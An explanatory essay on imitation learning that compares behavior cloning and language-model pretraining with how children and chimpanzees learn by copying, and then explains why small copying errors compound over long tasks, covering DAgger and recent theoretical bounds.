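# Learning from Human Examples: Whether Machines Learn the Same Lessons as People, and How Close Imitation Comes to Human Competence

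## What it means to learn from human examples

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of a person, or sometimes a program, performing a task. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. In an early case from 1988, the neural network ALVINN learned to steer a van from examples of human driving, so nobody had to write a formula for driving well. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the same difficulty with language models, since the helpfulness of an answer is also hard to put into a formula. Any such system raises the questions of whether it learns the same lesson from the examples as a person would and how much skill it can gain by copying.

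### Demonstrations and policies

A demonstration is a record of a person or another expert doing a task. It is usually a sequence of pairs, each containing what the demonstrator observed at one moment and did next. People who train robots commonly record demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for example with a joystick, while a computer logs each observation and command. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, calls this perhaps the most direct form of demonstration and adds that a scripted controller can replace the person. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), for instance, the demonstrator is a search program that looks for good orders in which to process a list of jobs.

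Textbooks and surveys tend to call the demonstrator "the expert", which can mislead because the word refers to a role in training that even a clumsy driver can fill. Santana notes that human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and make jerky movements.

The system learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. When the possible actions form a list, the network gives each one a probability. At a junction, for example, it might assign 0.7 to turning left, 0.2 to going straight and 0.1 to turning right. For an action on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, it can output the value itself.

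### The behavior cloning loss

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is ordinary supervised learning. The model receives an observation and learns to predict the demonstrator's action, which counts as the correct answer. Training requires a single number, the loss, that gets smaller as the model imitates the demonstrator more closely.

Santana derives it by asking how probable the demonstrator's recorded actions would be if the policy had been choosing. If the recorded pairs are independent of one another, the answer is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each recorded action. (They are not really independent, because one moment of a drive leads to the next, but the assumption makes the calculation manageable.) A product of many probabilities is awkward to compute with, so the next step is to take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.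 Reversing the sign makes a better fit correspond to a smaller number, and dividing by the number of pairs gives an average:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid o_j)$$

Here $M$ is the number of recorded pairs, $o_j$ is the $j$-th observation, and $a_j$ is the action the demonstrator took. The network's parameters are $\theta$ and the resulting policy is $\pi_\theta$, so $\pi_\theta(a_j \mid o_j)$ is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's action given $o_j$. A recorded action adds about 0.11 to the sum if the policy gives it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than mild doubt does. Training computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves them all a little in that direction, and repeats this over small batches of pairs. For continuous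 actions, Santana uses the squared distance between the demonstrator's action and the policy's, which serves the same purpose.

The formula rewards only agreement with the demonstrator, with no term for whether the van stayed on the road. It also covers only situations the demonstrator met, which is why small copying mistakes can grow over a long task (compounding error).

A single pair records one action and none of the alternatives. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, illustrate this with a car at a crossroads. The learner sees only that the driver turned right, although the driver's inclination might have been 80 percent right and 20 percent left. The proportions show up over many records. If drivers at that crossroads turn right in 80 of 100 recorded cases, a policy that gives "right" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of about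 0.50, while one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of about 0.93. The policy with the lowest average loss reproduces the drivers' mix of choices, including any mistakes.

### Text as a set of demonstrations

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar describe this process in terms of policies. The observation is the text so far, for example "The color of the sky", and the action is the choice of the next token, "is". Adding that token to the text gives the next observation, after which the model might choose "blue". Every sentence a person has written can therefore serve as a demonstration, with one observation and one action for each token.

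Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly human text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the standard objective for this stage. Written as a loss for one text $x$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text, $x_i$ is token number $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Training then averages over all the texts. Put $x_{<i}$ in the place of the observation and $x_i$ in the place of the action, and this is the behavior cloning loss.

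Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on chosen example answers, using the same formula as pretraining. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, treats the two stages as the same operation. In both, a model given "The quick brown fox" should put its highest probability on "jumps", and then, given "The quick brown fox jumps", on "over". During fine-tuning, the observation includes a user's request, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the example answer.

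*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes most language model training as imitation learning. The description is mathematically right, but the demonstrators are an odd group. A driver who records demonstrations for a robot car is trying to drive well, whereas the people whose writing goes into pretraining were arguing, joking, selling things or asking for help, and pretraining teaches the model to copy all of it.

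### Inferring the goal, and adding a reward

Behavior cloning copies what the demonstrator did, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal behind the behavior. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as the difference between how an expert solves a task and why the expert acts that way. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, under which the demonstrator's behavior would make sense. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use that function to train the system, which tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to more reward. For example, a driver who slows down near a school might be keeping to a speed limit or protecting children. A system that had inferred the right goal would drive appropriately near a playground with no sign. However, the inference is uncertain. Sun and van der Schaar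 stress that different assumptions lead to different reward functions from the same records.

Sometimes the goal is clear from the start but hard to reach. The rules of Go define a win exactly, but a program that plays at random will hardly ever play a good game, so it learns almost nothing useful from winning and losing. Sun and van der Schaar describe how AlphaGo and AlphaStar, the systems that Google DeepMind built for Go and the video game StarCraft II, used human games to start and guide their learning and reinforcement learning to take it further. Because the results of this approach, called reinforcement learning started from demonstrations, depend on both the human games and the reinforcement learning, we can't tell from a high score alone what the human games contributed.

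Researchers do not name these methods consistently. Sun and van der Schaar use "learning from demonstrations" for methods that combine examples with a real reward, while Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list nearly the same phrase as a synonym for imitation learning as a whole.

### Same behavior, same rule, same success

Saying that a machine learned a task from people can mean several things, and an example from cooking can distinguish them. Suppose a new cook spends a week watching a chef make risotto. The chef adds a ladle of hot stock, stirs, and adds another when the rice has absorbed the last. On that stove, with that pan, the chef adds a ladle about every two minutes.

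The most modest claim is that the cook *behaves like the chef in familiar cases*. At the same stove, with the same rice, the cook adds stock when the chef would have added it. Researchers can check this for a machine by holding back some demonstrations during training and then computing the loss on them.

A larger claim is that the cook follows *the same rule on new cases*. What the cook saw in a week of watching fits at least two rules: add stock when the rice has absorbed the last ladle, or add stock every two minutes. The first is the intended rule, the one the chef meant to teach. The second is a shortcut, a rule that fits the examples but differs from the intended rule elsewhere. On a hotter burner, where the stock disappears in one minute, a cook who goes by the clock will scorch the rice. Only a case like this, where the rules differ, can show which one the cook learned. Another month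 at the old stove would not, because there both rules add stock at the same time.

The diners care about neither of these, only whether the risotto is good, and *the same level of success* can vary independently of everything above. A cook who bakes the rice in the oven and hardly stirs it may please them just as well, while another who understands absorption perfectly may still serve a poor dish because it is underseasoned. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis argue similarly that some tasks require a machine to follow the expert's exact path, while others allow a different path to a similar result.

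For robots, the gap between behavior and success is a practical problem. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physical AI* that completing a physical task depends on its effects in the world, not just on a plausible sequence of actions. They imagine a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. The gripper may close without securing the cup. Even if every motion succeeds, the cup may still be dirty, so cleanliness needs a separate test.

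Close copying can also limit success. Santana observes that a perfect imitation of flawed demonstrations reproduces the flaws. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that imitation learning does not generally aim to outperform the expert, though they list methods that add something to imitation for that purpose.

### Average, expert and demonstrator level

"Human-level" describes how successful a system is, but its meaning depends on which humans the system is compared with. Common choices are the average person, an expert, and the demonstrator whose behavior the system copied.

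*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes using a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school to represent the average person. The people and the AI system would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's score would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. The proposal covers ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and a system can be far above the median on one and below it on another. It deliberately scores what a system accomplishes rather than how, so a high percentile is evidence that the system succeeds at the tasks but little evidence that it follows the same rule as people.

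Many published comparisons rest on weaker samples. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. They would rather place each test item on a scale based on the share of the world population that could solve it. They estimate that share by asking a language model to extrapolate from the results of existing tests such as PISA, the international survey of school students. Their criticism holds however accurate those estimates are, because the same machine score can look high or low depending on who took the test.

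Expert baselines also vary. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares AI with professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years of experience on average. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shorter tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones, so expert performance on a hard task can be far from perfect. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, sets a stricter standard. At least two of its 24 specialists attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. If two specialists scored 40 and 70, a system that scored 60 would beat their average but fall short of the baseline.

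The most direct standard for judging imitation is the demonstrator's own level, which can be high or low. Suppose diners give an average adult's risotto 40 points out of 100 and a leading chef's 90. A cook who trained under that chef and scores 70 is better than the average adult but worse than the chef, who is both the expert and the demonstrator. A cook who learned by copying a flatmate with a score of 20, and who now scores 30, has beaten the demonstrator but is still worse than the average adult. For a language model, even the demonstrator's score is hard to state, because the training text comes from enormous numbers of writers who differ in skill and mostly never attempted the test in question.

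The makers of leading language models do not train them by imitation alone. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, presents the company's flagship model as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model behave as people intend). The system card for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 also states that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason. The text that such models imitate is itself only partly human. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text in the training corpus, alongside prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. The test scores of these models therefore reflect human examples combined with synthetic text and reinforcement learning. To find how much the human examples contributed, researchers need a model that has had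 no reinforcement learning, or two versions of one model that differ only in that stage.

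## How people learn from watching other people

In the risotto example, a cook could copy the chef's movements or work out the chef's goal and reach it another way. Psychologists call the first imitation and the second emulation, and they have run many experiments to find out which of them children use. The results provide a standard for judging what a machine learns from an example.

### Imitation and emulation

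*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) defines imitation as learning some part of the form of an action, so that the learner produces a recognizable copy of it. In emulation, the learner notices what the action achieved and tries to get the same result another way. If a child sees a neighbor knock apples off a tree with an upside-down rake, the child could imitate by swinging an upside-down rake or emulate by throwing a ball at the branch.

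An emulator has to understand how the parts of a task cause the result, and can then adapt when the circumstances change. An imitator only has to reproduce the actions accurately, so imitation works even when the learner doesn't know why the actions help. In machine learning, behavior cloning resembles imitation, while inverse reinforcement learning comes closer to emulation.

### Toddlers and unfinished acts

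Showing a learner a failed attempt is a good way to tell whether they copy the movements or pursue the goal, because the two require different behavior. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys he had built for the study, so no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull, and another was a box with a buzzer that the child could sound by pressing a button with a stick.

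Ten children watched an adult succeed three times with each toy. Another ten watched him try and fail. For instance, his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, and his stick came down beside the button. He did not comment on the failures or look disappointed. A third group of ten received the toys without a demonstration. A fourth group watched the adult handle the toys for the same length of time without trying to do anything in particular. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

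The children who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, against 38 of 50 for those who had seen it succeed. The other two groups performed it in 12 and 10. The children who had seen failures took 5.1 seconds on average, compared with 4.0 for those who had seen the finished act, a difference that was not statistically significant, so they were not finding the act by trial and error. A policy trained by behavior cloning on the same failed attempts would have learned to copy the failures, such as letting its hand slip off the dumbbell.

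Meltzoff ran a second experiment to test whether the movements alone could have shown toddlers what to do. He showed the dumbbell to sixty more 18-month-olds. Half watched a person's hands slip off it, and half watched a mechanical device whose pincers pulled and slipped in much the same way. Sixty percent of those who watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 percent of those who watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers interpret people's movements, but not a machine's, in terms of goals. However, this experiment used only one toy, and Horner and Whiten caution that such results could have other explanations. For example, a child might learn from a person's straining hands that the toy comes apart, without thinking about what the person wants.

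The ten children in the aimless-handling group watched the adult make arbitrary movements that had no effect, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inward. Nine of them copied at least one such movement, compared with two of the thirty children in the other groups. Meltzoff had not planned to study this copying. Toddlers of the same age therefore completed an act when they could see a purpose in it and otherwise copied just the movement.

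Knowing the purpose also seems to help infants learn from a successful demonstration. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, Fagard and colleagues placed a toy car out of reach of 16-month-olds, who at that age do not work out on their own how to fetch it with a rake. Some of the 70 infants only saw an adult use the rake. Others first saw her stretch toward the car and heard her say she couldn't get it. According to the editorial *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants were more likely to learn to use the tool when the adult showed her intention first.

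### Whether infants weigh the adult's reasons

In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király asked whether infants consider why an adult chose a particular method. They showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. For some infants, her hands lay free on the table. For others, as *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes, she had wrapped herself in a cloth that covered her hands, as if she were cold. The infants copied the forehead touch much more often when her hands had been free.

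Gergely and colleagues explained this as a kind of reasoning, in an account known as rational imitation. An adult who could have used her hands must have had some reason to use her head, so the method may be worth copying. If her hands were busy, she had no choice, and an infant with free hands can press the lamp by hand.

Simpler explanations soon appeared. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* proposes that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a cloth may distract infants from what she does with her head. Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that infants copy when the adult's posture resembles their own and the action has a visible effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that other explanations also fit the results behind this theory.

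The effect does not always appear. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, 10 of 20 16-month-olds copied the forehead touch within 20 seconds when the adult's hands were covered, and 4 of 10 did so when her hands were visible. No children in a group without a demonstration used their heads, so the infants had learned the action from the adult, but they showed no sign that they had considered her reasons. With only ten children in one group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two conditions. There is therefore much stronger evidence that infants copy an odd action than that they reason about why the adult chose it.

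### Chimpanzees, children and useless steps

Horner and Whiten tested whether learners stop imitating once they can see how a task works. They built two puzzle boxes, identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. A demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The first step was useless because a barrier under the top hole kept the stick away from the reward, and anyone watching the transparent box could see this.

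The learners were 12 chimpanzees, aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 nursery school children with a mean age of four years and one month. Horner and Whiten counted how many of each learner's stick insertions went into the useless hole. The figures are medians:

| Learners and order of boxes | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent first | 8% | 0% |
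| Children, opaque first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box mostly dropped the useless step once they could see inside. Those that started with the transparent box kept ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque, which suggests they remembered what they had seen. The children copied the useless step every time. Children in a pilot study had thought that copying was the point of the game, so Horner and Whiten tried to remove any pressure to copy in the main experiment. The demonstrator told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and then left the room.

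Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so those with the opaque box may have learned where to poke rather than how. But they tended to lift or slide the door open as the demonstrator had, which is better evidence that they copied an action. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) found the same general contrast between the species, with chimpanzees mainly reproducing results and children often reproducing the actions.

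Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the children's habit and tried to train them out of it. They first taught 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. The experimenter would tap a plastic jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, and he praised children who said that the feather was silly. He then opened new, largely transparent puzzle objects using both useful and useless actions, and left each child alone to get a toy turtle out. The children still copied the useless actions. Compared with children who had never seen the objects opened, their odds of performing the useless action were 147 times as high on one object and about 22 and 5 times as high on the other two.

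The experimenter then told the children that the study was over. Pretending to be in a hurry, he asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall significantly on two of the three objects. On the third it fell, but stayed well above the rate among children who had seen no demonstration. In another experiment, he warned 29 other children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out. They copied as often as the children in the first experiment.

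Lyons and colleagues conclude that children who watch an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object come to believe that every step is necessary, including the useless ones. The children copied the sequence of changes to the object, but not every movement. When the adult turned a wire basket by an awkward handle, 78 percent of the children who copied this useless turn found an easier way to do it. A behavior cloning policy trained on the adult's hand motions would reproduce the awkward grip.

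Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe two possible causes of useless copying other than false belief. Children may think that everyone ought to do the task this way, or they may copy everything at first and refine it later. *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information* gives some support to the second explanation. Its participants, both children and adults, performed 46 percent of the useless actions on their first attempt at a puzzle box, 40 percent on their second and 38 percent on their third. The decline was small, and most of the useless copying remained on the third attempt.

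Adults as well as children overimitate, meaning they copy steps that serve no purpose. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate, posing as a visitor, open it with some useless steps. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied all of these steps, although they did not know they were in an experiment. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that overimitation even increases with age.

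### Skill that has to be copied

People's tendency to copy even useless steps makes more sense given what they usually have to learn. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with the reinforcement learning researcher, Patel summarizes an argument by Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture evolves. To live on seals in the Arctic, a hunter must know how to find a seal, prepare the bait, kill the animal and process the food so that it is safe to eat. The sequence is too long and the reasons for it too obscure for one person to work out. Over many generations, a community arrives at a method that works. Young hunters learn it by imitating their elders, perhaps adjusting it slightly, and later generations inherit the adjustments, so the skill grows.

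Emulation would often fail here, because a learner can see that a stick has missed a reward in a transparent box but cannot see which step of a recipe removes a poison. If leaving out a necessary step may be fatal and keeping a useless one only wastes a few minutes, copying everything is safer. This fits researchers' view, as described in *Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly 'optimal-' rather than 'over-' imitators*, that faithful copying plays a crucial role in the gradual improvement of human culture.

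A young hunter who copies the elders' whole method gets food as safe as theirs. But if the seals disappear and the community has to eat something else, the hunter won't know which steps still matter.

### Whether children learn by imitation at all

Patel raised Henrich's argument because Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, had just denied that children start out by imitating. Sutton thinks infants wave their hands, move their eyes and see what happens, with no examples of which movements to make. He holds that psychology recognizes prediction and trial and error, but not imitation, as basic forms of animal learning. Patel answered that babies try to shape their mouths as their mothers do and later repeat words they don't understand. When Patel brought up school, Sutton called formal schooling an exception that nobody should base a theory on. Sutton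 accepted Henrich's account of culture, but as "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction.

Sutton's remark about examples points to a real difference between babies and imitation learning. A robot trained by teleoperation gets a record of the exact commands it should have sent to its motors. A baby who hears the word "milk" gets the sound but no record of what the speaker's tongue and throat did, so the baby has to find the right movements by babbling and listening. Because the baby gets the goal from another person but finds the means by trial and error, this is closer to emulation than to imitation by Horner and Whiten's definition. Both men are therefore partly right about speech.

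Sutton's broader claim, that psychologists find nothing like imitation except perhaps in extreme cases, conflicts with the experiments. Meltzoff's toddlers copied pointless movements with toys they had never seen, and visitors to Edinburgh Zoo copied a stranger's useless steps. Sutton could reply that an 18-month-old has already learned to move its hands by trial and error, and that imitation only selects among movements the child has mastered. That is plausible, and Meltzoff's experiments don't rule it out. But even if imitation depends on trial and error in this way, it could still account for much of what people learn afterward.

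His argument is strongest for the first six months of life, the period he asked Patel about. Meltzoff and Williamson cite a 1977 report by Meltzoff and Moore as evidence that infants imitate at just 12 to 21 days old. Powell and Spelke (2017) write that newborns imitate a limited range of facial expressions and that infants of three to five months imitate a limited range of vocal sounds, but that the interpretation of both findings is controversial. For example, a newborn who sticks out its tongue at an adult doing the same may just be excited by a face. Even if the findings hold, imitating a few expressions and sounds is much less than learning a new skill by watching.

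How large a part imitation plays in human learning depends on what one wants to explain. Sutton wants to understand what people share with squirrels, and imitation may well play only a small part in that. Patel wants to know how people came to build semiconductors, and Henrich's argument gives imitation a much larger part there. Language models imitate first, through pretraining on human text, and then undergo reinforcement learning, which reverses the order Sutton describes in infants. Sutton thinks imitation is the wrong place to start, and he doubts that such models can learn from experience at all.

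### Choosing a tool for a new use

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik compared children, adults and language models in 2023. They distinguished passing on what people already know from discovering something new, and tested discovery with problems in which the usual tool was missing. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with a compass, and a teapot, which looks irrelevant but has a round base to trace.

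Children and adults usually chose the useful object. The language models did about as well as people at judging which objects belonged together, but less well at choosing one that would do the job. A model can learn that rulers go with compasses from how people write about them, but choosing the teapot requires attention to its shape and to the result, as emulation does.

Those models are now several generations old, so their scores do not show what current models can do. Testing a newer model on the same problems would not settle the question either, because its training text may include the published answers. A fair repeat would need new problems, given to children and adults as well as to the models.

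## Why small copying errors grow over a long task

In the late 1980s, a network called ALVINN learned to steer a van by copying a human driver. Good drivers rarely stray, so recordings of their driving contain many examples of holding the lane and hardly any of steering back from the edge of the road. Sooner or later, a network trained on these recordings turns the wheel slightly too little. The van ends up a little to the right of where the person would have been, and the camera shows a view that is rare in the training examples. The network's next choice is then less reliable, so the van moves further out and the view becomes even less familiar, a process called compounding error.

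A person who drifts toward the verge steers back without having watched anyone do it, because they know the van should stay on the road. Behavior cloning doesn't give the network that knowledge. Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore created the missing examples of recovery by shifting and rotating the recorded images so that the van seemed off-center. He paired each altered image with the steering that would bring the van back. This works when someone can calculate the right correction, which is fairly easy on a flat road and much harder for a robot folding a shirt.

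### The square of the task length

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage such mistakes can do. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate their result, and the reasoning behind it is short. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each worth at most one point, and that in the situations the demonstrator meets, the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same situations as the demonstrator. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. After that mistake the demonstrations may offer no guidance, and in the worst case the policy loses every remaining point, of which there are at most $H$. Adding this up over the $H$ steps where the first mistake could happen gives

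$$\text{expected loss} \le H \times \varepsilon \times H = \varepsilon H^2$$

Ross and Bagnell also found that the loss does grow with the square of the task's length in one task with only three possible situations, so the bound is not merely pessimistic.

Suppose a policy has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task, independent of the other steps. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. If it never recovers from a mistake, it fails at the step with the first mistake and every step after it, about 37 steps on average. This number matches the 37 percent only because 1 percent of 100 is one. If the policy recovers at once, it fails at only one step on average. The table shows how these results change with the length of the task.

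| Steps in the task | Runs without a mistake | Steps lost if it never recovers | Steps lost if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 82% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 13% | 114 | 2 |

Without recovery, doubling a task from 10 steps to 20 makes the loss almost four times as large, as expected if loss grows with the square of the task's length. Doubling it from 100 to 200 only triples the loss, because a run cannot lose more steps than it has. With recovery, the loss doubles each time the length does. At 200 steps and the same mistake rate, a run loses 114 steps without recovery and 2 with it, so recovery can matter far more than a modest improvement in copying.

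### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The policy first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. These labeled situations join the training set, the policy trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats. If a driving policy tends to drift to the right, the training set soon contains many views from the right-hand side of the road, each labeled with the steering an expert would use there.

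The three researchers tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which a person supplied the correct steering, and on Super Mario Bros., in which a planning program supplied the correct moves. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both. Only the racing game involved learning from human examples, but the method works the same way with either kind of expert.

DAgger can teach a policy to recover from mistakes, so how much it helps depends on how recoverable those mistakes are. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter, $\mu$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterward. The bound for DAgger grows with $\mu H$ instead of $H^2$. When a car drifts within its lane, an expert can correct it after a moment of poor driving, so $\mu$ is small and the loss grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.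 If the car goes over a cliff, no later action helps, so $\mu$ can be as large as $H$ and the bound grows with $H^2$ again.

DAgger also needs an expert who remains available throughout training, which Foster and colleagues note is expensive or impossible in many applications. The expert has to come back after every round, instead of recording, say, 50 demonstrations by teleoperation and being finished.

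### When length stops mattering

Foster and colleagues argue that the disadvantage of copying from a fixed set of recordings, rather than learning with an expert at hand, is smaller than these results suggested, because an average mistake rate leaves out how the mistakes are distributed. If a policy has an independent 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step, about 63 out of 100 runs of 100 steps will contain a mistake. A policy that gets every step wrong in one run out of 100 and makes no mistakes in the others has the same average rate, but 99 of its runs are perfect. The important measure for a long task is the share of runs in which the policy departs from the demonstrator at any point.

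Foster and colleagues prove that training with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that language models use in pretraining, keeps this share low however long the task is. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, their bound is

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the average reward of the demonstrator's policy $\pi^\star$ minus that of the copy $\hat\pi$. On the right, $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the most reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $\delta$ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The number of steps, $H$, does not appear. If a run can earn only one point, for success at the end, $R$ is 1 and length makes no difference. If each step can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows in proportion to length, as it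 does for DAgger when mistakes are easy to correct.

The copy and the demonstrator behave identically until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement during a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The proof relies on this. It doesn't depend on how badly the copy behaves in unfamiliar situations, because it assumes that any run with a disagreement loses everything and then calculates how few such runs there are.

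The theorem requires that one of the policies available to the learner match the demonstrator's exactly, and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, so that a longer task does not mean more to learn. If every step has separate parameters, the error again grows with the square of the task's length. The number of demonstrations needed also grows with the square of the length when the demonstrator's choices vary and every step earns reward.

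A language model satisfies some of these conditions. It chooses from a finite list of tokens, applies the same parameters to each one and trains with the logarithmic loss. But the people who wrote its training text did not all continue a sentence the same way, and there is no reason to think any setting of its parameters reproduces them exactly. A program that copies another game-playing program fits the conditions better. Foster and colleagues used demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning for the Atari game BeamRider and a simulated two-legged walker. The copies did as well on long versions of the tasks as on short ones, and slightly better in BeamRider. Length also made little difference in simplified tests of text generation, although those results were less clear.

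Foster and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, no method that consults an expert during training can do better for every set of policies. They add that consulting an expert may still help in practice, for example when no available policy matches the expert.

### When actions are continuous

This analysis treats an action as either the same as the demonstrator's or different, which suits words and chess moves better than steering. If the driver turned the wheel 3.20 degrees and the policy turns it 3.21, the copy is excellent but still counts as different, and an exact match will practically never happen. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which more examples bring the learner ever closer to the right action while the probability of a mismatch stays at 1. Rounding the angles to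 a fixed list of values does not solve the problem, because the rounding errors can also grow.

They then ask how fast small errors can grow in a system that looks harmless. The demonstrator's rule is smooth and contains no randomness. The system is stable, which means that the effect of a small push dies away, as when a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. It is stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. Even so, Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which a learner can copy the demonstrator's recorded actions with an average error of about $\varepsilon$, but the error when the policy runs by itself is at least proportional to

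$$1.05^H \times \varepsilon$$

until it reaches a ceiling. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

Two machines that respond differently to the same controls can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Each has its own operator, whose habits keep that machine steady but would make the other swing more and more widely. The learner has too few recordings to tell which machine it will control. Leaving the controls alone would be safe on both machines but would not copy either operator. A smooth policy that copies well will destabilize one of the two machines, and on that machine each small error leads to a larger one.

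The result covers every method that learns only from recorded data, including inverse reinforcement learning without further trials. It assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. It also assumes a simple policy that reacts smoothly to the current situation alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same everywhere. The proof for stable systems depends on these restrictions on the policy. Simchowitz and colleagues show that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable under any policy when the system is unstable if left alone, like a humanoid robot that falls unless it keeps adjusting its balance. However, ordinary behavior cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over neighboring situations.

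Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their difficult systems. Behavior cloning with the squared-distance loss drifted far from the demonstrator. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it, drifted less, and even less when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Over a long run, sending no commands worked better than every learned policy, because the system settled on its own.

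Cars, drones and robot arms have continuous actions, and engineers rarely know exactly how they will respond, so these parts of the theorem's setting are common. The theorem also uses specially built pairs of systems, which are uncommon. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used has continuous actions too, but its copies did not get worse over longer runs. The theorem means that good copying in a stable system does not guarantee good performance over a long run, but it does not imply that a particular robot will fail.

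### Committing to several actions at once

Most current robot policies use action chunking: they observe the scene once, predict a short sequence of actions, and carry out several of them before observing again. This seems an odd way to reduce compounding error, since a robot cannot correct a mistake it has not yet observed.

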